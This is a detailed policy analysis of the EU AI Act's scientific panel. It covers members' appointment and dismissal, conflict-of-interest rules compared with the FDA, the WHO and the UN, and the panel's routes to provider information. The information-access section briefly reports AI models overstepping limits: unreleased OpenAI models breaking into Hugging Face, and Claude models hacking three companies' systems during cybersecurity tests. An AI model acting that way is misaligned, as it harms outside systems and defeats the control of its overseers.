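The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, suggested detailed amendments to the draft rules in its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024). The table compares its main proposals with the final rules.

| Proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|
| List the technical fields that the panel needs | Left out of the Regulation, but the 2025 call lists eight fields |
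| Appoint one to three nationals per country | Adopted, with an exception to protect coverage of expertise |
| Fill vacancies through a new call | Reserve list, with a new call where necessary |
| Require consultation with civil society, academia and industry | Hearings are optional |
| Let a simple majority issue an alert | Adopted |
| Publish declarations of interest within two weeks | Publication "without undue delay" |
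| Publish alerts without naming the model or provider | Not adopted |
| Publish a summary of the AI Office's decision on each alert | Not adopted |

The institute may have had little influence on the adopted proposals. Zenner's account suggests that governments would have pushed for national places anyway. The institute argued that a higher majority threshold made little sense for alerts that do not automatically lead to designation.

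The Commission was probably right to keep the reserve list. The institute argued that such a list could exclude people who were busy during the original call or had gained experience since. That is a fair concern in such a fast-changing field, but the first call took almost a year from launch to the announcement of members. If the Commission ran a new call for every vacancy, a seat could stay empty for half a term.

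The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) had more success with a different request. It pointed out that the draft set no deadline for the AI Office to process the panel's requests, and the final Regulation gives the office two weeks.

### How members can lose their places

The Commission can end the membership of an expert who resigns, breaches confidentiality or no longer meets the independence requirements. The AI Office can also dismiss members for breaking the independence rules, including the duty to keep declarations of interest up to date. The Regulation does not guarantee a hearing before dismissal or provide for an appeal, though a dismissed member might be able to go to the EU courts.

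The 2025 call adds a vaguer ground for dismissal, allowing the Commission to remove members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations". This probably refers to people who fall ill or stop attending, and a panel needs some way to replace them. But it could also be read to cover a member whom officials find obstructive. Since the Regulation has no such ground, a member dismissed on this basis could argue that the call cannot add one.

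The Commission can drop members more easily by waiting for their terms to end, when it can decline to renew anyone without having to show misconduct. All 60 terms end together, in mid-2028 for the current panel, and replacements serve only the rest of the term. A member who hopes for a second term therefore has some reason to avoid displeasing the Commission, especially in the second year. Staggering the terms so that a third of the seats came up each year would at least prevent the Commission from replacing the whole panel at once.

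### Membership at the WHO and the FDA

The WHO Director-General has more freedom than the Commission. An Emergency Committee's members serve for a particular event, and the Director-General decides how long they stay. The Director-General must choose them for the expertise that the event requires and, as far as possible, for a fair geographical spread. Governments have some influence over the roster from which most members come, because each country can ask the Director-General to include one expert.

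A WHO committee can therefore consist of specialists in the disease at hand and need not cover every possible danger. But members have no continuing position to protect them, so a Director-General who disliked one committee's advice could choose different people for the next event. The committee does elect its own chair, unlike the EU panel.

FDA committees are more permanent. The FDA invites nominations publicly, and people may nominate themselves. Members serve terms of up to four years, which usually overlap. The FDA can also add temporary voting members for a particular meeting, which brings in specialists but gives the agency some control over who votes on a drug.

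The FDA's regulations allow it to remove an advisory committee member for good cause, such as repeated absence or a bias that prevents objective advice. The FDA must renew most committees' charters, their founding documents, every two years, so a committee can end if officials let its charter lapse.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

Such appointments may not be secure. On 9 June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. The committee advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a sister agency of the FDA, on who should receive which vaccines.

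Kennedy said that the committee had too many conflicts of interest and that dismissing every member would restore public trust. He also wrote in The Wall Street Journal that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Overlapping terms are meant to stop a new government from immediately replacing the experts it inherits, but they offered no protection once Kennedy decided to dismiss everyone. Two days later, he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or vaccine policy.

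The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued in a federal court in Massachusetts in July 2025 over changes to Covid-19 vaccine recommendations, and later challenged the new committee too. In March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy provisionally suspended the appointments of 13 of Kennedy's members and the votes the new committee had taken. He found that the government had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act's requirement of balance. The health department said it expected a higher court to overturn the ruling.

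The judge's order concerned the replacements and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members. US law generally allows officials to remove people they appoint, unless another rule prevents it. The courts could examine the new committee because it was required to be balanced, but they did so only nine months after the old members were dismissed.

The Commission would find it harder to dismiss the whole EU panel in one day, because it would need a ground for removing each member. It would not need such grounds to replace them when their terms end in 2028. Anyone challenging the new selection would have to rely on the rules about expertise, independence and representation, and the Regulation gives the Commission considerable discretion in judging all three.

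### The FDA's expert panels of 2025

Officials can also leave a committee in place and ask other people for advice. In 2025, when the FDA was holding fewer advisory committee meetings, Commissioner Marty Makary convened separate "expert panels" on subjects including talc, hormone treatment for menopause and antidepressants in pregnancy.

The FDA chose the participants for each event, and they gave individual opinions instead of voting on the agency's questions. These panels were quick to organise, and the public could watch them online. But they operated outside the normal committee system, which has standing members and rules on balance. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel on antidepressants badly unbalanced and said it paid too little attention to the harms of untreated depression.

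The European Commission could also consult other scientists about a model instead of its panel, since the Implementing Regulation does not prevent this. Unlike an FDA committee that was not consulted, however, the EU panel could still send an alert about that model.

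## Screening members for conflicts of interest

Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model have worked for an AI company, tested its products or taken its research money. A regulator that wants their advice has to decide which of these ties it can accept. It usually lists the ties that matter and asks candidates to declare theirs. Officials then check the declarations. If they find a conflict of interest, they can exclude the person, require recusal from particular matters, or grant a waiver that lets them take part anyway.

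In its 2025 call for applicants, the European Commission defined a conflict of interest as an interest that may compromise a person's capacity to act independently and in the public interest, or that others could reasonably perceive as doing so. A member can therefore have a conflict without acting in bad faith. Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic already matter because the EU panel has contributed to the AI Office's questions to both companies.

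### Declaring and checking interests

All applicants to the EU panel had to complete a declaration of interests covering jobs, consultancy, board seats, research support, investments, patents, public positions and the interests of close family. Most questions cover the past five years. The Commission rejects incomplete declarations, and the AI Office checks public information, such as an applicant's publications.

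According to the guidance attached to the call, officials decide case by case whether a declared interest is a conflict. If it is, they can refuse to appoint the person or appoint them with restrictions, such as staying out of certain meetings, not drafting certain opinions, or abstaining from discussions and votes on particular items.

The Commission publishes members' declarations with their biographies, but the form has no column for amounts, so readers may not be able to tell a grant of €5,000 from one of €5 million. The Implementing Regulation also does not require the Commission to publish the restrictions it places on members, so readers may not learn whether a member whose laboratory took money from a company must sit out decisions about that company.

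The AI Office receives the panel's alerts and also helps run the secretariat that manages conflicts of interest, so its officials have a say in who may work on those alerts. There is no sign they have misused this power, but officials who did not want a particular alert could find a reason to recuse its author. It would be better for someone outside the AI Office to decide contested cases and publish the reasons for each decision.

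### What Article 10 forbids

Article 10(2) of the Implementing Regulation requires experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. During their term of office, experts may not be employed by such a provider or have a contractual relationship with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The last clause may apply only to contracts, which would forbid any job with a provider but allow a harmless contract. Or it may apply to jobs as well, in which case a member could work for a provider if officials thought the job would not affect the member's independence. The first reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since it is hard to imagine a job at an AI company that could not affect someone's independence from AI companies.

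The 2025 call omits the Regulation's qualifying clause. It requires that candidates neither work for a provider nor have a contract with one, both when they apply and throughout their term. Taken literally, this would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, because a subscription is a contract with a provider. It could also exclude many academics, since a university that releases an AI system under its own name can be a provider under the AI Act. The Commission presumably intended neither result, and it can use the qualifying clause to avoid both.

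But the clause also leaves more significant contracts to officials' judgment. Researchers who test a model before its release often sign a confidentiality agreement with the provider, and former employees may still be bound by the terms on which they left. Officials could decide that such a contract does not affect a member's independence, and Article 10 does not require them to explain why.

The table sets out how the rules treat the main kinds of tie.

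| Tie | Does Article 10 expressly bar it? | What applicants must declare |
|---|---|---|
| Job with a provider during the term | Yes | Jobs in the past five years |
| Contract with a provider during the term | If it could affect independence | Consultancy and other professional relationships in the past five years |
| Former job with a provider | No | Jobs in the past five years |
| Shares in a provider | No | Current holdings above €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes |
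| Research funding from a provider | Only if it creates a contract that could affect independence | Support in the past five years to the applicant or the applicant's institution |
| Philanthropic funding | No | The same, if the funder has an interest in the panel's field |
| Work for an evaluator that providers pay | Probably not | Jobs and consultancy in the past five years |
| A relative's job or shares | No | Interests that others could see as undermining independence |

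Article 10 arguably covers more than its two examples, jobs and contracts. The sentence starts with a general duty to be independent, which a member with most of their savings in one AI company would struggle to meet. Officials can also treat any declared interest as a conflict, whether or not Article 10 mentions it. But the text gives members little help in knowing in advance which other ties are acceptable.

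### Former employees and shareholders

Article 10 applies only to the term of office, so someone could leave an AI company one month and join the panel the next. Miles Brundage, one of the panel's two American members, worked on policy at OpenAI until October 2024. Former employees know how a company makes decisions about safety, which outsiders rarely see. They may also still have friends there, or have left after a disagreement, so it isn't obvious whether a former job would bias them for or against the company.

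Shares are a simpler problem. A member who left a company with stock could lose money if an alert delayed the company's next model. Article 10 does not require members to sell, and shares in a private company may be hard to sell. A ban on holding shares in providers, with time to sell where necessary, would deprive the panel of little expertise, because the ability to test models does not depend on owning stock.

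Members must also declare relevant interests of their spouse or registered partner, children and parents. This leaves out siblings and unregistered partners, unless the member mentions them under the form's final question about anything else that could undermine independence.

The rules cover future jobs less thoroughly. Members must promptly report changes, including "upcoming activities", which should cover an accepted job offer and perhaps serious negotiations. But the Regulation sets no waiting period before a former panel member can join a provider. Given what leading AI companies pay, the prospect of a job could influence a young researcher more than a past grant.

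### Grants, donors and paid evaluators

A company that funds a professor's research usually signs the agreement with the university. The professor may then have no contract with the company, even though the money pays for the professor's students and equipment. The declaration form handles this better than Article 10 does, because it also covers support to the research entity an applicant belongs to. It also covers non-monetary support, which should include free access to a company's models.

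Philanthropic money is harder to classify. A foundation that pays for research on AI risk may have no commercial interest in the results, but its donors may have invested in AI companies. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. A researcher funded by such a foundation has no contract with either company and might not know about the investments.

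The form covers support from nonprofit bodies "with an interest in the field of activity of the scientific panel", but does not define such an interest. If wanting stricter AI rules counts, many safety researchers would have something to declare. Applicants must also declare positions in which they represented interests or defended an opinion in the field. An opinion is a weak reason to exclude a scientist, since anyone who has studied a danger for years has probably formed one, but disclosing it helps readers.

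The hardest cases involve organisations that test models for their developers. Apollo Research, which panel member Marius Hobbhahn co-founded, tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. When a provider pays for such work, it normally contracts with the evaluation organisation, so a member who works there would have no contractual relationship with the provider. However, the member's salary could still depend partly on keeping the provider as a client.

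The Commission has stricter rules for experts who evaluate models on its behalf. The *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (European Commission, July 2026) requires it to consider whether an expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with the provider concerned or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to the expert if it gives reasons, and the Commission can end the appointment if the objection clearly shows that the expert does not meet the criteria.

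A member with a recent contract might therefore be able to help write an alert about a model but not evaluate it for the Commission. This difference makes some sense because an evaluator may see a company's source code and trade secrets, while an alert can be based on public evidence. Applying the 12-month check to members who draft alerts would still be sensible.

The AI Office has also been developing criteria for the outside evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop in July 2026, where the office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) said the workshop would not cover the requirements for the scientific panel. But if the office scores the independence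 of Apollo or a similar organisation, the score would be useful evidence about panel members who work there.

### Alerts that members start themselves

Under Article 7 of the Implementing Regulation, the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it appoints members to a task. Members who begin an alert themselves don't need to be appointed, so Article 7 does not require anyone to check them for conflicts before they start work. The secretariat still has a general duty to manage conflicts.

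A member's general declaration may not be enough when that member drafts an alert. The member might have declared a small grant from one AI company, which seemed harmless when the Commission appointed the panel. The grant looks more important if the alert is about that company's main rival.

The panel can deal with this in its rules of procedure, which must already include rules for applying Article 10. Members drafting an alert could declare any ties to the provider, its competitors and its major investors when they start, and the whole panel could do the same before the vote. Recusals would make an alert harder to pass, because it needs the support of a majority of all members, including those who cannot take part.

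The WHO and the FDA can screen people more easily because they usually know the subject beforehand. Each WHO Emergency Committee deals with one event, so the WHO can ask about ties to companies that make the relevant vaccines or treatments. Its standard declaration form covers paid work from the past four years. The WHO now discloses members' interests, but it kept even the names of its 2009 influenza committee members secret until the pandemic was over. The FDA screens its advisers again before each meeting for interests in the product under discussion and the companies that the meeting could affect.

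### FDA waivers

FDA advisers are also subject to Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law that forbids federal employees, including part-time advisers, from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances. It also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an employer, and an organisation with which the adviser is negotiating for a job. A deliberate violation can lead to up to five years in prison.

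The same law lets the official responsible for appointing an advisory committee member grant a waiver by certifying in writing that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential for a conflict. The FDA must normally publish the waiver before the meeting, with the type and size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it. Under its 2008 guidance, the agency generally would not let anyone with more than $50,000 at stake take part.

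EU officials can reach much the same result as a waiver by deciding that a contract could not affect a member's independence, and they need not publish anything about that decision. The EU rules look stricter than the American ones because they do not mention waivers. American officials have to be more honest about the trade-off, since they must acknowledge the conflict and explain why the expert is worth having anyway.

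The US law has gaps too. It mainly covers current interests, so it may not apply to a consultancy that ended last year, although separate ethics rules cover some relationships that look improper. It also doesn't cover payments that a company makes to an adviser only after the vote.

### Do financial ties change votes?

The FDA publishes its committees' votes and has disclosed many of its advisers' financial ties, so researchers have compared the two. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Overall, 28% of members disclosed a conflict, but only 1% were recused.

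Lurie and colleagues found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and voting. Excluding everyone with a conflict would have made most votes somewhat less favourable to the drug, but it would not have changed the majority's position at any meeting they studied. This is reassuring about the results of those votes but less informative about discussion. A respected specialist with a conflict can persuade colleagues who have none, and excluding the specialist's vote afterwards does not remove that influence.

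*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. It separated members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review from those who also had ties to its competitors. The odds of voting for the company were about 1.5 times as high for members with ties to that company alone as for members with no ties. For a member who would otherwise have a 50% chance of voting for the company, this would mean about a 60% chance.

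Members who sat on advisory boards for that company alone had odds about five times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to roughly 83%. Pham-Kanter found no such bias among members with ties to both the company and its competitors. One possible reason is that specialists who work for the whole industry do not depend on any one company. They may also be the most sought-after people in their field, and so able to risk annoying a client.

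These studies cannot prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A doctor who already thinks highly of a company's drugs may be more willing to advise it, and the company may prefer to hire such doctors. But if exclusive ties predict favourable votes, a regulator choosing a panel has a reason to avoid them whatever the cause.

The findings apply only loosely to AI. FDA members vote on whether a product is good enough, while the EU panel votes on whether a suspicion deserves attention, and there are far fewer leading AI companies than drug companies. Still, Pham-Kanter's results suggest that the AI Office should worry more about a member who advises one AI company than about one who has tested models for several. The tester may be biased in a different way, since an evaluator that depends on the whole industry has reason to stay on good terms with all of it.

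*Hidden conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the journal Science, examined 107 doctors who had served on committees that reviewed 28 drugs, all of which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. After the committees voted, 40 of the doctors received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the makers of those drugs or from competitors. Twenty-six received more than $100,000, and seven received more than $1 million.

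These payments do not show that anyone had made a promise before the vote. Companies and the FDA both choose prominent specialists, so some overlap is inevitable. But an adviser could reasonably expect paid work from companies after a vote, and conflict checks before the meeting would not detect that expectation.

Piller could trace the money because a US law requires drug and device companies to report their payments to doctors. No comparable public database covers AI companies' payments to academics. Under the Commission's guidance, a member's declaration also stays online only while the member is on the panel. Saving the declarations now would help anyone who wants to repeat Piller's investigation for the EU panel. Requiring members to report income from providers for two years after they leave would be more reliable, and would not stop anyone from taking a job.

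### The Hopveus ruling

In the EU, an expert's conflict of interest can also undo a decision based on the expert's advice. D & A Pharma, a laboratory, asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates new medicines for the EU, to recommend approval of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The agency's medicines committee advised against it, and the European Commission refused authorisation in 2020. The laboratory challenged the refusal, partly because of experts' links to other drug companies.

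It lost in the EU's General Court in 2022. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU (2024) set aside that court's judgment, as FRA's *CJEU Case C-291/22 P / Judgment* records, and annulled the refusal. The Court relied on the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires EU bodies to be objectively impartial. They must therefore offer enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt about bias.

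The European Medicines Agency could not avoid its duty to check experts for conflicts of interest by requiring the pharmaceutical laboratory to prove that an expert was biased, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *Marketing authorisations for medicinal products* (2024). Baker McKenzie's *EU Court of Justice requires EMA to conduct a more thorough check* (2024) explains that one member's conflict can compromise a whole committee's impartiality, even if that member behaves properly. According to the legal publisher LexisNexis, relevant links could include consulting for a company or leading a clinical trial for it, if the expert is assessing a potential rival to that company's product.

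Within days, the ruling led the agency to annul its neurology advisers' advice on Leqembi, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The advisers had met on 11 March 2024, three days before the judgment, and the agency annulled their advice because of possible conflicts of interest rather than any concern about the drug. Citeline's *Leqembi’s EU Approval Process Delayed Over Advisory Group COI Considerations* reported that this delayed the approval process.

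### Could a conflict undo action on an alert?

The EU panel will probably have to meet the same standard, because the Charter applies to the Commission when it enforces the AI Act. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) predicted this in a letter to the Commission six months after the ruling. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) cites the case and warns that providers will successfully challenge decisions if the panel is not objectively impartial.

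A provider would have difficulty challenging the alert, since an alert does not change the provider's legal position, but it could challenge a designation, a binding order or a fine that followed. Suppose the Commission designates a model mainly because of evidence in an alert, and the rapporteur turns out to have been a paid consultant to a competing AI company. This would closely resemble the situation LexisNexis describes, and the provider would not have to show that the rapporteur's tests were wrong.

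The Commission could point out in reply that the AI Office can gather its own evidence before it acts on an alert, and that the Commission can designate a model without an alert. A court might decide that the member's conflict made no difference if the Commission would clearly have reached the same decision from independent evidence.

That defence would be weakest where the office had copied the panel's reasoning because it lacked the staff to check it. It would also be weaker if the conflicted member then advised the Commission on what to do. The safest course is to have people with no ties to the provider or its rivals repeat the important tests, and to keep a record of this.

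Publishing members' declarations of interest makes a legal challenge easier, because a provider's lawyers can search them for ties to its competitors. This is a reason to deal with conflicts early rather than publish less, because the provider would have a much stronger argument in court if its lawyers discovered an undeclared tie after a fine.

A complaint can also go to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. In September 2026, the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy after campaign groups raised concerns about potential conflicts of interest, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). That case does not involve the scientific panel, but someone could file a similar complaint about a panel member. The Ombudsman's recommendations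 are not binding.

### The dispute over the UN panel

The United Nations' 40-member scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but cannot send alerts to a regulator. When Secretary-General António Guterres presented the proposed members, he said all would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*. The United Nations' *Panel Members* describes a group that includes people with private-sector backgrounds. Yoshua Bengio, one of the UN panel's two co-chairs, also sits on the EU panel.

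Critics asked how the UN would show that the panel was independent. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel's first report named its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The first report gave no funding amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture and that they did not doubt the members' integrity.

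Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel had criticised AI companies for assessing the safety of their own models, but then relied heavily on evidence from those companies. They wanted the UN to publish every member's interests and the terms of each donation, and to set up a standing conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. The article disclosed that one co-author, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

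The dispute grew in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Ahmed, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts". That admission alone does not show that the ties influenced the panel's report. But it is hard to reconcile with Guterres's promise, and the UN could have avoided some of the damage by disclosing the ties itself.

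The EU panel starts from a better position because the AI Act requires each member's declaration to be public. But Tucker and colleagues' complaint about missing amounts applies to it as well. Their demand for a standing committee also applies, because the AI Office still helps decide which of the panel's conflicts matter. Byline Times or another newspaper could easily ask the same questions about philanthropic money in Brussels.

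### Are there enough experts without ties?

A strict conflict-of-interest rule may exclude the people who know most. AI companies have the newest models and much of the computing power, so researchers often need their cooperation to do serious work. A panel whose members had never dealt with these companies might be independent but know too little to be very useful.

ICCL disagrees, arguing in its letter that conflicts must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. It says the Commission will easily find impartial experts, since it and the member states already fund the best academics. But ICCL also quotes Jonathan Kanter, then the head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, who said that in several fields it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert". If Kanter was right, finding impartial experts may be harder than ICCL suggests.

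*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), which ICCL cites, examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Among those whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. A ban on all past company funding would remove a large part of the field, although plenty of academics would still qualify and Europe's universities may differ.

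The FDA has faced the same problem with its advisory committees. Eastern Research Group, a consultancy hired by the agency, reported in 2007 that members with conflict-of-interest waivers tended to score higher on measures of expertise. The firm was unsure whether the agency could find equally qualified replacements without conflicts. Congress nevertheless limited the number of waivers from 2008, then dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that it made committees harder to fill.

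More recently, the Commission filled every place on the EU panel under a rule against current jobs and contracts with providers. It had many more applicants than places, so it could enforce that rule strictly. It is unclear whether it could have filled the panel if it had also excluded everyone with a recent grant, a former job at a provider or a post at an evaluation organisation.

It probably does not need to go that far, because experts with conflicts can share their knowledge without having a vote. The panel can hold hearings with outsiders, including company scientists, when it prepares an alert. An engineer who helped build a model can explain how it works and answer questions, then leave before the panel votes. ICCL suggests that if the Commission runs short of unconflicted experts, it should consider those with conflicts for the Advisory Forum.

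The Commission could ban panel members from holding shares in AI companies or doing paid advisory work for them, since neither is necessary for expertise. It could accept older grants and jobs if members disclosed them and recused themselves from matters affecting the company or its close rivals. Paid evaluators are the hardest group to replace, because few other people have tested unreleased models. They should be able to contribute evidence about a client's model, but someone else should draft the alert.

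## Getting information from the companies being watched

A panel member who suspects that a model is dangerous can usually test only the public version. The provider also has unpublished test results, versions of the model without safeguards, records of what the model did inside the company, and unreleased models. Unreleased models can also cause harm. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still under evaluation.

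Until August 2026, even the Commission depended on companies' goodwill. In May, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI intended to give the Commission access to a new model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet dealt with access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that the EU was still pressing Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos model. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both providers had told them about their incidents before the public found out, according to a news report carried by Euronext, the stock exchange operator.

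The Commission can now demand documents from companies, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that it has sent requests to dozens of them. The scientific panel has no such power. Its members can use information that is already available or persuade the AI Office to request more on their behalf.

### What members can find out on their own

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
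|---|---|---|
| Public access to a model | What the released version can do, including with new tools attached | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide |
| Published weights | How the model behaves with its safeguards removed | How the provider trained it and what it already knew about the risks |
| System cards (reports that providers publish with new models) | The provider's own tests and safeguards | Tests that the provider did not run or chose not to report |
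| Outside evaluations | A second opinion, sometimes from before release | Anything the provider did not let the evaluator see or publish |
| Incident reports | Harm that has already happened | Many near misses |
| Whistleblowers | Internal warnings and unreleased models | Most problems, because few employees come forward |
| Thematic hearings | Explanations from engineers, evaluators and other specialists | Anything that witnesses have promised to keep secret |

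A panel would naturally start by testing public models, but providers' terms of use often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a member who checks whether a chatbot will help make a pathogen could lose their account. The provider can also see the questions. If the model refuses to answer, the member learns that the safeguards worked that time, but learns little about what the model could do without them.

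Panel members can run a model with published weights on their own computers, so the panel can gather much better evidence about these models than about those that companies keep on their own servers. If most of its alerts concern models with published weights, this may only mean that those models were easier to test.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers two to 15 days to report a serious incident to the AI Office, depending on the harm. But the Implementing Regulation does not require the office to pass these reports to the panel. The office also runs the EU's whistleblower tool for the AI Act. An employee who writes to a panel member instead may have less legal protection, because the panel is not an official channel for such reports.

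The panel can gather evidence for an alert at thematic hearings, but it cannot force anyone to attend. The Commission must also publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, which would discourage an engineer who wanted to criticise an employer. Hearings are more likely to help with general questions, such as how to test a model's hacking ability, than to reveal what a company knows about a particular model.

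### The formal request

Article 91(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from a provider after a "duly substantiated" request from the panel. Articles 15 to 17 of the Commission's Implementing Regulation set out the procedure. Only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least a third of the panel, currently 20 of its 60 members, must authorise it.

The rapporteur must explain the purpose of the request and show that the task would be impossible without the information. This is awkward for an alert, which requires only a reasoned suspicion. The AI Office can object that the request is unnecessary if members already have good public evidence, or speculative if they have almost none. The strongest requests will come from members who have some evidence but need more. For example, a member could show that a public model gives partial help with a pathogen, then ask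 for the provider's results from the same test run without the model's safeguards.

The rapporteur must also show that the request covers no more than the task needs, in its amount, scope and level of detail. That is hard for documents nobody on the panel has seen. Naming particular tests from the system card would help.

The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. It has two weeks, as it does for an alert, and can likewise get more time by asking for more information. If it approves the request, it "may" prepare a Commission decision, so even an approved request might not lead to one. The office must give reasons for a refusal, but that duty does not clearly cover approved requests it fails to act on, though its regular reports to the AI Board should reveal them.

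If the Commission sends a demand, it sets the provider a deadline, and the AI Office makes the documents available to the rapporteur and contributors through a secure system. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and describe how the group will keep them confidential. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. A professor could therefore wait two months for documents and then be refused access because their university's security is weak. It would be sensible to settle the security arrangements before requesting any documents.

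Access is also temporary. The Future of Life Institute suggested it last as long as the task plus 30 days. The final rules set no fixed period but allow extensions for good reasons.

This procedure covers documents and information but not the model. Access to the model is possible only if the Commission decides to open an evaluation, for which it can appoint panel members. The rules on evaluations entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the European Commission. They let evaluators inspect and change a model's internal state while it is running, and they forbid providers from imposing technical limits that would materially impede the work. Such access would give a panel member far better evidence than any document.

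Article 17 covers only information that the Commission requested because the panel asked for it. It gives panel members no right to read what the AI Office already has, such as the answers that dozens of companies have been sending since August. The office can presumably share these with members working on a task, since all members have signed confidentiality declarations. But an unhelpful official could insist that the panel ask the Commission to request the same documents again.

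### An alert without a rapporteur

Alerts are one of the panel's tasks, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so members can use the formal route to request information for them. But members who start an alert on their own initiative do not automatically have a rapporteur to make the request.

The Regulation is inconsistent about who appoints a rapporteur. Article 7 gives the job to the Commission, in consultation with the chair. Article 15 refers to a rapporteur appointed by the secretariat, and the preamble refers to the chair and secretariat together. Officials have a part in the decision in all three versions, so members who want a company's documents must first persuade officials to appoint a member as rapporteur, and the Regulation sets no deadline for an answer.

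Officials have some reason to want this control, because without it any of 60 experts could start collecting signatures for access to a company's secrets. But a request already needs 20 authorisations, which prevents most frivolous ones, and the AI Office reviews the rest.

The panel could largely solve the problem with a rule of procedure that makes an alert's lead author its rapporteur within five working days, unless they have a conflict of interest. The secretariat would have to agree to the rule, and the Commission might have to confirm each appointment.

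### Voting on documents that few members can read

The Commission can appoint two contributors to work with a rapporteur, so at most three people can read the provider's documents. The panel needs 31 votes to issue an alert. Even if all three support the alert, 28 of their colleagues must approve it without seeing some of the evidence.

It is unclear how much the three can tell the rest of the panel. Article 17 restricts access to the information, so a detailed summary for the whole panel would probably break the rules. The rapporteur could say that the documents had strengthened the case without saying how. Some members would accept that from a colleague they trusted, but they couldn't tell if the rapporteur had misread a test result.

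The Commission could reduce this problem by picking two contributors who had no part in the original suspicion, preferably including one who doubted it. Their agreement would then mean more to the rest of the panel. The rapporteur could also ask the provider, through the AI Office, for a version of its information without trade secrets that all members could read. The Commission already provides for such versions in proceedings that may lead to a fine.

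All members of an FDA advisory committee normally receive the same briefing documents before they vote. The Commission has reason to be more cautious, because the EU panel is larger than most FDA committees and its members work in many countries. Still, it could let any member who has signed the confidentiality declaration read the documents on a supervised computer in Brussels, without making copies. This would require a change to Article 17.

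### How long it takes

The table shows the estimated time from the panel's first suspicion to the AI Office's decision on an alert. The two-week limits come from the Regulation, but the other figures are assumptions that are fairly optimistic for part-time experts.

| Step | Days, using public evidence | Days, using the provider's documents | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the public model and draft the alert or request | 21 | 14 | Assumption |
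| Appoint a rapporteur | 0 | 7 | Assumption; no deadline |
| Collect 20 authorisations | 0 | 7 | Assumption |
| AI Office reviews the request | 0 | 14 | Legal limit, without further questions |
| Commission sends its demand | 0 | 7 | Assumption; no deadline |
| Provider replies | 0 | 21 | Assumption; the Commission sets the deadline |
| AI Office arranges secure access | 0 | 7 | Assumption; no deadline |
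| Members read the documents and finish the alert | 0 | 21 | Assumption |
| Panel discusses the alert and votes | 7 | 7 | Assumption |
| AI Office decides whether to act | 14 | 14 | Legal limit, without further questions |
| **Total** | **42** | **119** | |

An alert based on public evidence would take six weeks, and one that used the provider's documents would take 17. Further questions from the AI Office could make this much longer. If the office asked a question on the twelfth day of its two-week review, the panel replied a week later, and the two weeks then started again, the review would take 33 days instead of 14. If this happened once with the request and once with the alert, the total would rise to 157 days, or about five months. By then, the office would only have decided whether to start a measure.

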